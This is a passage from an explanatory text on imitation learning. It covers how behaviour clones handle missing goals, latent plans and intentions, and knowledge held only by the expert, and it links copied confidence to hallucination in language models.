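Only the ticket pays €10, so a model asked for a return of 10 will always buy it. The model will earn €1 a week on average, while the man averages €3 and the bond pays €5. More data would only make the model more likely to buy the ticket. The Trajectory Transformer can make the same mistake if its search selects the winning draw as well as the purchase.

This problem doesn't arise when the model sees the full state and actions have predictable results, since an action that led to a high return once will do so again. When luck matters, one solution is to label each action with the average return that follows it. The ticket would then be labelled 1 and the bond 5, so a model asked for the highest return would choose the bond.

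### Predicting the future before the action

World-action models, a newer approach in robotics, first predict a future observation, such as a short video of the robot's next movements, and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, asks whether this makes them more capable than direct clones trained on the same demonstrations. If h is the history available to the model and y is the future observation, then

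Σ p(y|h) p(a|h,y) = p(a|h),

where the sum runs over all possible futures. The right-hand side is the policy that direct cloning learns. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two models therefore act in the same way.

At the fork between the airport and the harbour, a world-action model might first predict a view of the harbour and then take the turn that leads there. But if its input doesn't include the passenger's request, it will predict the harbour half the time and the airport half the time, just as a direct clone would turn each way half the time. Predicting the view may still make learning easier, especially if the model can first learn from large amounts of video.

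The equivalence assumes that the model samples its predicted future at random from the distribution it has learned. A model that always picked the most desirable future would behave differently, but its actions might not bring that future about, because p(a|h,y) only describes which actions accompanied that future in the recordings. For example, if the model picked a future with a winning lottery ticket, it would buy a ticket, even though that ticket would probably lose.

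Choosing well requires predicting and comparing the results of each possible action, and demonstrations may not contain enough information for this. Suppose a doctor gives a strong drug only to patients who look very ill, and the log doesn't record how they look. The treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even if the drug helps. Yu constructs a set of environments with two possible actions in which any method that learns only from demonstrations must choose badly in at least one. A single well-chosen experiment provides enough information to choose correctly in all of them.

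## Missing goals: supplying or inferring what the expert wanted

ALVINN, the steering network from the late 1980s, had trouble wherever the road divided. In the design Pomerleau described, the output layer had 45 units for different directions of travel, so the network could favour the left and right branches at the same time. The steering then often swung back and forth between them.

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, quote Pomerleau's account of this and trace the problem to the assumption that some function E gives the expert's action from the observation alone, a = E(o). As in the courier's lift, no such function exists at a fork, so they write instead

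a = E(o, h),

where h is the driver's internal state, including where she wants to go.

The clone can't observe h, but the driver can report part of it. In conditional imitation learning, she presses a button before each junction to show whether she will go left, right or straight on, and the clone receives this command along with the camera image. After training, a passenger or a navigation system gives the commands. "Turn left" leaves out most of h, including the destination, but it specifies which way to go at the next junction.

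Codevilla and colleagues trained clones on two hours of human driving in one simulated town. Each clone then had to drive 50 routes in that town and 50 in a second town absent from the training data. The routes each had a time limit and at least a kilometre between start and destination. A route planner supplied the turn commands.

| What the clone received besides the camera image and speed | Routes completed, training town | Routes completed, new town |
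|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 26% |
| A vector pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Turn commands, as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Turn commands, each with its own output module | 88% | 64% |

The vector gave the exact direction of the destination at every moment, but it hardly helped. The car tended to leave the road eventually and head straight for the destination. If the destination is ahead and to the left but the road on the left is a dead end, choosing the correct turn requires a street map and route planning, which the vector doesn't provide. The planner that issued the turn commands had the map and had already worked out the route. So the commands made up for the missing map and route planning as well as the missing goal, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

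Supplying a goal doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. On most stretches of road the command makes no difference to the steering, so a clone can predict most of the recording well while ignoring the command. This may be why the clone that received the command as an extra input did worse than the clone with a separate output module for each command, a design that can't ignore the command. On a physical one-fifth-scale truck, the clone with the extra input missed 11% of its turns, while the clone with separate modules missed none.

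In the training town, the clone without commands drove farther between infractions such as collisions (5.76 km) than the best clone with commands (2.34 km). Codevilla and colleagues explain that a car with no destination can take the easier road at every junction.

### Labelling a recording by where it ended

A driver can easily press one of a few buttons, but it is harder to list in advance everything that someone might want a robot arm to do. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) avoid needing such a list in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*. They asked people to play with a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, and did not record what the players were trying to do.

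The method cuts a short window out of the recording, takes its last state as the goal, g, and trains the clone to reproduce the actions in the window:

π(a | s, g).

The arm records 30 steps a second, so an hour of play has 108,000 steps and almost as many windows of 32 steps. Each window comes with a goal that the recorded actions reached. After training, a person supplies the goal, for example as an image of the desk with the drawer open.

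The last state of a window may not be what the player wanted. Someone reaching for the block might knock the drawer shut, and the label would then include a shut drawer. This is harmless if a user later wants the drawer shut, because the movement did shut it.

Labelling by outcome can also include lucky successes, as with the lottery ticket in the previous section. Suppose players try to get a ball into a cup either by placing it, which always works, or by throwing it, which works one time in 20, and they try each equally often. Of the windows that end with the ball in the cup, about 95% show a placement and 5% a lucky throw. A clone given this goal will therefore throw the ball about 5% of the time, and most of those throws will miss. But a clone without goals would throw it half the time, so labelling by outcome shifts the clone towards methods that work.

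### Latent plans

Even when the input includes the goal, there may be several good ways to reach it. Lynch and colleagues give the example of placing, tossing or bouncing a ball into a cup. The robotics paper *DreamFormer* (2026) describes the same difficulty with play data. A clone could again average or mix the different movements.

Lynch and colleagues add a latent variable, z, a short list of numbers that the model learns to use as a summary of the player's plan. Training involves three networks:

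- The plan recogniser sees the whole window, including the actions, and outputs a distribution over plans, q(z|τ), where τ is the window.
- The plan proposer sees only the first and last states and outputs its own distribution, p(z|s,g).
- The policy, π(a|s,g,z), receives a plan drawn from the recogniser's distribution and has to reproduce the recorded actions.

The loss is the usual cloning loss plus β KL(q‖p), which penalises the difference between the recogniser's distribution q and the proposer's distribution p. The penalty trains the proposer to give high probability to the plans the recogniser finds in the data.

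At deployment, the robot hasn't acted yet, so the recogniser has no actions to encode and is discarded. The proposer produces a distribution over plans from the current state and the goal. The program draws one plan from this distribution, and the policy follows it for 32 steps, or about a second, before the program draws another. During that time the plan is fixed, but the robot still reacts to every new observation, which a robot executing a chunk of actions does not do.

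The policy may learn to ignore z, as the keypad from the previous section shows. Suppose 33333333 and 77777777 both open the same door, and the policy can remember the digits it has entered. If it ignores z, its loss is 0.69 on the first digit and zero on the other seven. If it uses z, its loss is zero on all eight digits, because the recogniser receives the code and can encode it in z. But the proposer receives only the keypad and the open door, so it has to give each plan a probability of one half, which makes the penalty 0.69. With β = 1, the total is the same either way, so the training objective does not favour a useful z.

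With β = 0.5 the penalty falls to 0.35, and using z becomes worthwhile. Lynch and colleagues found that a β below 1 was enough to stop their policy from ignoring the plan. However, lowering β also weakens the penalty for mismatch between the proposer and the recogniser, so the proposer may produce plans that the policy was never trained on.

They tested the method on 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer. For comparison, they trained a separate clone for each task on 100 demonstrations of it, about an hour and a half of data in total. The play recordings ran to about seven hours.

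| Method | Success from exact object positions | Success from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| A separate clone for each task | 70.3% | 66.5% |
| Play, with goals only | 77.9% | 58.7% |
| Play, with goals and latent plans | 85.5% | 69.4% |

The plans added 7.6 points when the model received exact positions. They added 10.7 points with camera images, but the figures behind this second gain each have a margin of error of 11 or 12 points, so it is uncertain. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the good results. With only 30 minutes of play and exact positions, the full method still succeeded 71.8% of the time, slightly more often than the clones trained on three times as much data. Lynch and colleagues point out that play is far more varied than demonstrations. By their measure, it covered 4.2 times as many kinds of interaction in the same recording time.

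### An earlier way to make the latent matter

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) had dealt with the ignored latent more directly. It extends generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy acts in a simulator and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. The policy is trained to make the discriminator fail. InfoGAIL also gives the policy a code, drawn at random at the start of each episode, and trains a further network to predict the code from the policy's behaviour. The policy receives a reward when the prediction is right, so it has to behave differently under different codes.

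Li and colleagues recorded 80 short drives in a racing simulator. In each drive, the driver passed another car on either the left or the right. After training with two codes and no labels, the guessing network correctly sorted 81.9% of the expert's state-action pairs by side. An ordinary image classifier, which needs labels, correctly sorted 90.8%.

Plain GAIL, without a code, failed to imitate the expert. Its car passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. The discriminator scored state-action pairs one at a time, so the policy could score well by mixing pairs that looked like a pass on the right with pairs that looked like a pass on the left, even if the whole drive resembled none of the expert's.

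### Intentions that change along the way

InfoGAIL keeps its code fixed for a whole episode, but people often finish one thing and start another. A common way to find such changes in unlabelled recordings is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between using the current model to estimate which intention was behind each part of the data and updating the model as if those estimates were right.

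Suppose a driver passes three forks on every trip. On half her trips she turns left at all three, and on the other half she turns right. The model has two equally common intentions. It starts with an arbitrary 60% chance of turning left under intention 1 and 40% under intention 2.

A trip with three left turns then has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216 under intention 1 and 0.4³ = 0.064 under intention 2, so the probability that it came from intention 1 is 77%. By symmetry, the probability for a trip with three right turns is 23%. Updating the model with these probabilities raises the chance of a left turn under intention 1 from 60% to 77%. The next two rounds raise it to 97% and then 99.998%, by which point the model has separated the two kinds of trip without any labels.

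If the same recordings are split into single turns and shuffled, the method makes no progress. Intention 1 gets 60% of the credit for each left turn and 40% for each right turn. The update then leaves its probability of turning left at 60%, as does every later round.

Seo and Unhelkar's system, IDIL, applies expectation-maximisation to intentions that can change at any step. It learns a policy for each intention, π(a|s,z), and a switching rule, p(z′|s,z), which gives the probability of moving from intention z to intention z′ in state s. In each round, it finds the most probable sequence of intentions behind every recording, then retrains the policies and the switching rule on those sequences. It retrains them with IQ-Learn, an existing imitation method that also learns from the model's own runs in the environment, so IDIL needs a simulator as well as recordings.

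In the landmark tasks, an agent moves around a small square area, earning 10 points for its first visit to each landmark and losing 0.1 per step. The expert is a program that picks any landmark it hasn't visited, goes there, and repeats. In the box tasks, someone carries boxes to a truck, either alone or with a robot partner. The recordings with a partner came from real people. The table shows the best average score that each method reached during training.

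| Task | Expert | Plain cloning | IQ-Learn without intentions | IDIL | IDIL with 20% of recordings labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 landmarks | 15.2 | −8.7 | −2.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | −7.1 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| 4 landmarks | 29.1 | −10.4 | −8.7 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −6.3 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| Boxes, alone | −46.8 | −200 | −45.7 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
| Boxes, with a partner | −67.6 | −200 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

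On the box tasks, IQ-Learn matched the expert without modelling intentions. The state shows where every box is, so this result fits Laroche and colleagues' theorem that a policy without memory can earn the same average reward as one with memory. Plain cloning's complete failure on these tasks must therefore have a cause other than the missing intentions, probably compounding error.

Intentions made a large difference on the landmark tasks, where the state contains only the agent's position. They may also have made up for missing history. With two landmarks, the agent can choose its next destination from the last one alone, but with four or five it also needs to know which others it has visited, and IDIL's switching rule doesn't record that. This may partly explain why IDIL fell behind the expert. Intention labels closed some of the gap, so errors in inferring the intentions must have contributed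 too.

Seo and Unhelkar also compared the inferred intentions with the true ones, using the version of IDIL with some labels. The inferred intentions were correct at 93% of steps with three landmarks, 83% with five, 62% when carrying boxes alone and 60% with a partner. On the box tasks, IDIL scored as well as the expert even though it inferred the wrong intention at about two-fifths of steps. They also gave IDIL four intentions on a set of simulated walking and running tasks whose recordings show no sign of changing intentions, and it again scored about as well as the expert. A good score is evidently weak evidence that the intentions in the model are real.

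### Switching that depends on the past

Some changes of mind depend on more than the present state and the last intention. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) tests this with a simulated agent that heads for a goal on a five-by-five grid and sometimes gives up when it meets a barrier. Its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points with each barrier, up to 90%. It will probably carry on after one barrier but has a 60% chance of turning back after four, and the recordings don't show how many it has met.

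Their model, PRISM, has a small recurrent network that reads the recording step by step and outputs a probability for each intention, so it can learn to keep such a count. PRISM also learns a reward for each intention instead of a policy. It assumes, much as Baker and colleagues did, that the expert plans for that reward with occasional mistakes. If f_k is the network's probability for intention k, the estimate after taking the expert's action into account is

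P(z = k) ∝ f_k π_k(a|s).

On the grid, PRISM predicted held-out behaviour better than the alternatives, and in the run that the paper illustrates, its estimates followed the hidden count. It was less successful at recovering rewards. Its error in expected value was lower than that of a method that assumes a single reward for the intention to give up (5.60 against 6.74), but higher for the intention to reach the goal (2.40 against 2.06).

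Sheng and colleagues then used recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations, where a mouse could get water at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for an earlier method with a fixed-length memory. Sheng and colleagues call the intentions water, home and explore, because one led towards the water, another led towards the exit, and the third had no clear destination.

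The third dataset came from people operating real robot arms. PRISM with four intentions divided the recordings into recognisable phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. The typical probability of the recorded action rose from 8% with one intention to 31% with four and 44% with six, and was still rising. Sheng and colleagues show the results for four because with five or more the phases became too short to interpret.

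These probabilities may be too high, because the network's input at each step includes the action the expert took at that step. Suppose an expert tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right. If one intention always turns left and the other always turns right, the network can use the recorded turn to pick the matching intention and give that turn a probability of 1, even though the turn was unpredictable. If Sheng and colleagues calculated their scores from this output, as their formulas suggest, extra intentions would raise the score even when they correspond to nothing in the expert. A penalty on rapid switching between intentions limits this effect in the mouse experiment, but the robot experiment had no such penalty.

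### Purpose or style

A latent variable is trained to make the recorded actions easier to predict, and the expert's goal may not be the information that helps most. Suppose two drivers, one gentle and one abrupt, each make trips to the airport and the harbour. Each trip has 600 frames and one fork, and the latent can take only two values. Knowing the driver might lower the loss by 0.01 in every frame, or 6 in total, because driving style affects every action. Knowing the destination lowers it by 0.69, and only at the fork. The latent will therefore encode the driver, and the clone will still choose at random at the fork.

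A larger latent could hold both, but nothing in the training would keep them separate or indicate which is which. The latent could also encode what the expert knew about the world, which the next section covers.

The latents in the experiments above seem to be of different kinds. Li and colleagues' two codes both serve to get past the other car, so they differ in how they do it. Lynch and colleagues' policy already receives the goal, so its latent plan mainly has to describe how to reach it. *PLATO* (2022), a later paper on learning from play, describes the plan's role in similar terms. Lynch and colleagues did find that, even without task labels, windows involving the drawer had similar plans, as did windows involving the buttons. But the recogniser's input was the whole window, including which object moved, so this shows only that it can recognise an activity it has been shown.

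One way to find out what a latent means is to change its value, keep everything else fixed, and watch what the model does. Seo and Unhelkar did this with three landmarks, and each of IDIL's intentions took the agent to a particular landmark. That looks like purpose. A stricter test would put a wall in the way. An agent with a destination should go round it and arrive at the same place, while an agent that had merely learned to veer left would end up somewhere else. (Even this can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation tested.)

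### Choosing a value in use

During training, the value of z comes from the expert's own recording. When the clone acts alone, it has to come from somewhere else.

The simplest option is to draw the latent variable z at random, as InfoGAIL does. The first action then follows the marginal policy, but later actions are consistent with the first. In the keypad example, a clone that draws z once will always enter a complete code, but if only one of the two codes opens today's door, it will still be wrong half the time.

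IDIL's switching rule imitates how experts tend to choose their next intention. This works well when any choice an expert might make is acceptable, such as when the agent can visit landmarks in any order. It doesn't help when the right choice depends on what the current user wants.

A user who wants to set z by hand needs to find out what each value does, because the numbering is arbitrary. In the example with three forks, swapping the two starting guesses would have made intention 2 the one that turns left. Someone has to watch how the clone behaves with each value, or label some of the recordings, as Seo and Unhelkar did.

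The model can also infer z from a sample of the behaviour it should match. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that InfoGAIL is unsuitable for simulating a particular driver when its codes are chosen at random, since the code may not fit that driver's style. It proposes a "burn-in demonstration", a stretch of the driver's real behaviour from which a trained network infers the code before the clone takes over. This suits style, which shows in every frame, but a destination may not show until the first fork, after the clone has started driving.

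Codevilla and colleagues' turn commands have none of these problems, because the driver fixed their meaning when she pressed the buttons. But they cover only the choices someone labelled, so a passenger can ask the car to turn left at the next junction but not to stop outside the bakery.

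## Missing knowledge: when the expert knew something the model does not

A clone that lacks a goal can draw one at random and pursue it, which is good enough if any of the expert's goals would do, but it can't do the same with a missing fact. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, so she always opens the box with the prize. The recordings show which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she was told.

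If each box holds the prize half the time, a clone trained on these recordings opens each box half the time and finds the prize half the time. That much is unavoidable. The real trouble comes after the clone has picked box 1 but before it has looked inside. In every recording where the expert picked box 1, the prize was there. If θ is the prize's location, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

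so the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same with box 2.

The calculation is right for a spectator watching the expert, because her choice depends on what she was told. It is wrong for the clone, because nobody told the clone anything. Ortega and colleagues correct it by treating the clone's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which gives no evidence about anything that came before it. The odds then stay where they were:

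P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = P(θ=1) = ½.

The clone can still learn from the effects of its actions. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2.

### An intention or a fact

Whether an action is evidence depends on what causes what. Ortega and colleagues note that if the choice determined where the prize went, the clone would be right to expect a prize.

Intentions can work like this. In the earlier keypad example, 33333333 and 77777777 both open the door. A clone that has entered a 3 at random should treat it as a sign that it is entering the code of 3s, because that keeps it consistent and no fact about the world contradicts it. If it instead treated each digit as an intervention, both codes would remain equally likely at every step, and it would complete one of them only one time in 128.

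Now suppose that only one code opens the door each day, and the expert knew which. The clone should still finish the code it started, but it shouldn't assume that code will work. If the door stays shut, it should try the other one. The recordings show eight 3s or eight 7s and then an open door, whether one code works each day or both do, so the clone can't learn from them whether the code it picks is sure to work.

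One person's intention can also be a fact that someone else can get wrong. For example, a taxi passenger chooses the destination, so turning the taxi towards the harbour doesn't make the harbour the right place to go.

### Latching

The same mistake can make a clone ignore evidence that it is wrong. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), studies a bandit problem with five levers, or "arms", one of which is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one, and she pulls it 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. After each pull, a signal indicates success or failure, but it is wrong 30% of the time. (They tested many error rates, and these are convenient for a calculation.) The clone sees all the past pulls and signals.

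Suppose the clone starts with arm 1 and the signal reports failure. The probability of this signal is 0.3 if arm 1 is correct and 0.7 if another arm is. Each arm was equally likely at first, so the correct posterior for arm 1 is

0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) = 0.10.

A clone trained only on the expert's recordings also counts its own pull as evidence. The expert would pull arm 1 with probability 0.9 if it were correct and 0.025 if it weren't, which gives

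(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) = 0.79.

The failure should have halved the probability of arm 1, from 0.20 to 0.10, but the probability has almost quadrupled. The clone will probably pull arm 1 again, and a second failure raises its estimate to 0.98, when the correct value is 0.04.

Swamy and colleagues call this latching. It resembles the copycat problem, in which the clone learns a shortcut that a better-trained clone would avoid. But a latching clone may already have the lowest possible loss on the expert's recordings, so more data or a larger network won't help.

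In the bandit experiments, off-policy clones, which learn only from recordings, either matched the expert in the long run or failed badly, and a small change in either error rate could switch the outcome. In a typical failure, the clone was still repeating its first arm after 2,000 pulls, and that arm was the right one in only one episode out of five.

We can estimate how often the signals must be wrong for a clone to stay stuck on a wrong arm. The clone treats its own pulls as evidence for that arm and the signals as evidence against it. The pulls outweigh the signals if the expert is more reliable than the signals. When the expert pulls either the correct arm or one particular wrong arm, it pulls the wrong one 0.025/0.925 = 2.7% of the time, so a clone can stay stuck if the signals are wrong more often than that. If the expert pulled the correct arm only half the time, this threshold would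 rise to 20%. Cloning a more reliable expert is therefore riskier, which fits the finding that off-policy clones coped with a wider range of signal errors when the expert made more mistakes.

### Training on the clone's own guesses

On-policy imitation avoids latching by including the clone's own guesses in the training data. In DAgger, a standard method of this kind, the clone acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation, and the clone trains on her answers.

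In the bandit problem, the clone might pull arm 1 and fail, and the expert then says she would pull arm 4. The clone chose arm 1 without knowing which arm was correct, so over many episodes, arm 1 is correct in only 10% of the cases where the clone tried it first and failed. The cloning loss teaches the network this frequency without anyone explaining cause and effect. Ortega and colleagues propose essentially the same training, which they call counterfactual teaching.

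Old recordings can't replace the expert's answers. If the expert pulled arm 2 in a recording and the clone pulls arm 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with arm 1 doesn't help either, because the expert in it probably knew that arm 1 was correct. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is true even if the recordings contain every possible sequence.

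Swamy and colleagues also tested two simulated bodies that had to run at a target speed, which the expert knew from the start. In one task, the clone could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it found out the target speed after 200 steps. Ordinary clones earned sharply less reward when they were given the last five steps of history. With DAgger, history caused no sharp drop in reward, and it eventually helped the policies predict the expert's actions more accurately. These results are stronger evidence that on-policy training prevents the harm from history than that it lets policies use history to earn more reward.

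Their theory explains when an on-policy clone can catch up with the expert. Its average reward per step approaches the expert's as episodes get longer, provided that two conditions hold:

- **Identifiability:** the history must eventually reveal what the expert knew. In the bandit problem, this fails only if the signals are wrong exactly half the time.
- **Recoverability:** early mistakes must not be too costly. If one wrong action costs at most D in total when the expert takes over afterwards, and the clone's error settles at ε, then its average shortfall per step is at most εD.

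A wrong pull in the bandit problem has no lasting effect, so the clone can experiment safely. When picking mushrooms, an expert who knows the poisonous species never eats one, but a clone that has to find out by eating one may die before it can use what it learned.

For off-policy clones, the corresponding bound sums all the errors from the start of the episode, and Swamy and colleagues prove that on some tasks the shortfall is about as large as the bound.

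On-policy training has another limitation. The commuter from the first section knew from a friend's text which station entrance was shut, so she never had to check. Whenever the clone asks her what she would do, she names the entrance she would walk to. The clone can learn from her answers how likely each entrance is to be the right one, but not that it should check which one is shut.

One solution is to record people who don't have the knowledge either. In *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026) recorded operators handling a bar without knowing where its centre of mass was. The operators gripped the bar in the middle, and if it tilted, they put it down and gripped it somewhere else. The trained robot keeps an estimate of the hidden property and updates it when the bar moves differently from what a learned model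 predicted. This follows Ortega and colleagues' rule, since the estimate depends on the effects of the robot's actions and not on which actions it chose. The method seemed to improve success rates on several tasks, but in simulation the robot succeeded only about 30% of the time when the centre of mass was somewhere the demonstrations hadn't covered.

### Copying a better-informed writer's confidence

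Leo Gao applied a similar argument to language models in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). People ask questions and express doubt when they lack information. A model trained to imitate their writing will produce questions and expressions of doubt about as often as they did, even if it has much less information.

A clone that cannot see what the writer knew, z, learns the marginal policy, which is the writer's policy averaged over z. Sampling from that policy is equivalent to guessing z and then writing like someone who had seen it.

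Suppose the customer-support agents who look up refund dates in a database find the date 95% of the time and otherwise say they don't know, and the dates fall equally often on each of the five weekdays. A person without the database would say "I don't know" every time, but a clone without it will name a day in 95% of its replies. It will be right in a fifth of those, so 76% of its replies will be confident and wrong.

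Gao's main worry is that this failure is hard to notice. If a developer forgets to give the model some information that the writers had, the model will guess, and its guess will look like any other answer. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model that has more information than the writers did will ask for information it doesn't need. The argument also applies when the model and the writers have the same information but differ in skill. If the writers were good at mental arithmetic, a clone that is bad at it will use a calculator too rarely.

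A wrong guess can also lead to more errors. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text, and in the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was. The model may therefore treat its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and make further errors based on it.

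Douglas and colleagues tested a small transformer on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were always the same, but the other five changed from game to game, and only the expert knew them. After training on the expert's games, the model predicted far too confidently that its own attempts would open the lock. Training it on its own games, with the failures labelled, cut their measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training couldn't supply the five positions that only the expert knew.

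### Does this explain hallucination?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are usually well calibrated after pre-training, so that statements to which the model gives a probability of 20% are true about 20% of the time. This is compatible with Gao's claim, which is about what the model does rather than its internal probabilities. The support clone can correctly give each weekday about the same probability and still write "your refund will arrive on Thursday", with no sign of doubt.

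Kalai and colleagues prove that calibration of this kind makes some errors unavoidable. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. The example fits Gao's account well because the people who wrote down those birthdays knew them.

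Missing knowledge doesn't explain every hallucination. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model had the whole word, so private knowledge held by the writers of its training text can't explain the mistake. Models also repeat falsehoods that those writers believed.

The argument also does not explain by itself why hallucinations survive later training. Gao expected reinforcement learning to help, because a model with the wrong level of confidence earns less reward. Kalai and colleagues show that this depends on the scoring. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero.

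They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.5, a mistake loses one point, so the same guess would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and "I don't know" becomes the better answer. Vempala, a co-author, points out in a talk that post-training reduces hallucination but also makes models less well calibrated.

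The problem remained in late 2026. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of short factual questions, every model tested expressed more confidence than its accuracy justified. Reinforcement learning that encourages models to express uncertainty helps but doesn't remove the problem. The paper also describes a dilemma we would expect from Gao's argument. Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold things it knows, while training it only on correct answers teaches it to guess. To avoid both, whoever writes the examples would need to know what the model knows.

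Gao was therefore right that the problem would last, but cloning is only part of the reason.

### Teachers who have seen the answer

A more direct test of Gao's argument uses the same network as both expert and clone, so the two differ only in the information they are given. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 difficult maths problems. The model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" an average of 182.5 times per answer when it was given only the problem, and 8.8 times when its input also included the full solution.

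They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested it without solutions:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on answers written without the solution | Trained on answers written with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME25 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC23 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

All the training answers were correct, so the harm came from how they were written. Gao's argument predicts this, but the answers written with access to the solution were also only about a sixth as long, and a model that learns to write less has less room to reason. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of expressing doubt. It trained a similar model on the model's own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed,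 and the model's AIME24 score fell from 50% to 30%. Losing these expressions is evidently harmful even without a better-informed teacher.

*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) contains perhaps the clearest example of a clone acting as if it had seen what its teacher saw. Students trained with a teacher that had extra information sometimes referred to "the given solution", even though they had received only the question.

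These students learned through on-policy distillation, the language-model counterpart of DAgger. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives probabilities for each next token, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. In the bandit problem, this kind of training made up for the missing knowledge. In maths, Kim and colleagues found that it lowered the AIME24 score by about 40% when the teacher had the full solution, and by less when the teacher saw only the final write-up without the reasoning. *DOPD* (2026) reports small gains early in training, followed by a decline.

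The results differ because the maths student gets no signal when it goes wrong. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the history reveals what the expert knew. Nothing in the student's answer reveals the solution unless the student works it out, and a teacher that already has the solution favours text that skips this work. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that under a common form of the loss, the best the student can do is match the teacher's average over everything the teacher might have seen. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, says that extra information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

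*PAST* (2026) proves that a student sometimes learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The task is to write T binary digits that are all the same, and the student starts by choosing each digit at random. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished answer and recommends that digit at every position, so it would always succeed on its own. But the last digit is random and unrelated to the earlier ones, so the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often at each position, just as the student already chooses them. With eight digits, the student succeeds one time in 128, like the keypad clone that chose each digit independently.

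Ordinary cloning would solve this task. The teacher's own answers are all 0s or all 1s, so a clone would pick the first digit at random and then repeat it. This latching works here because the hidden digit is like an intention, in that either value is fine as long as the student sticks to it. So on-policy training isn't always the better choice when something is hidden.

### When the expert is noisy

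On-policy distillation has a clearer advantage when the expert makes random mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who follows a good policy π* but, with probability η at each step, acts according to some noise distribution ν instead:

π_η = (1−η)π* + ην.

The clone has to match the good policy, not the noisy one. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed to learn it can grow exponentially with the length of the task, roughly as (1−η)^(−H) for H steps and an error rate of η. With an error rate of 20% and 31 steps, only about one recording in a thousand contains no errors. If one error spoils everything after it, the recordings show very little about how to do the later steps correctly. With on-policy training, the required number grows at most with the square of H.

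They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, where the expert corrupted each token with probability 0.2 and wrote only random tokens after its first error. Ordinary cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the expert. A variant in which the student always writes its most probable token reached perfect accuracy, probably because the expert's label is still right most of the time after a correct start. A student that samples its tokens soon makes mistakes and rarely gets to ask the expert about later steps from a correct start, while one that takes the most probable token can stay on the correct path.

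In a second test, a small model had to learn school maths from a larger model whose output was so random that it solved no problems. Only one version of the new method made any progress.

These results don't apply to an expert who knows more than the clone. Random errors average out because the most common label is the right one. In the prize-or-frog problem, the expert's labels are always right, but her labels for a thousand new pairs of boxes would still be split evenly between box 1 and box 2.

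### Choosing which clues to trust

If no expert is available to correct the clone, assumptions about what causes what can partly make up for the missing corrections. Causal imitation learning uses a diagram of these assumptions, with an arrow from each variable to those it influences, to decide which inputs the clone can safely use.

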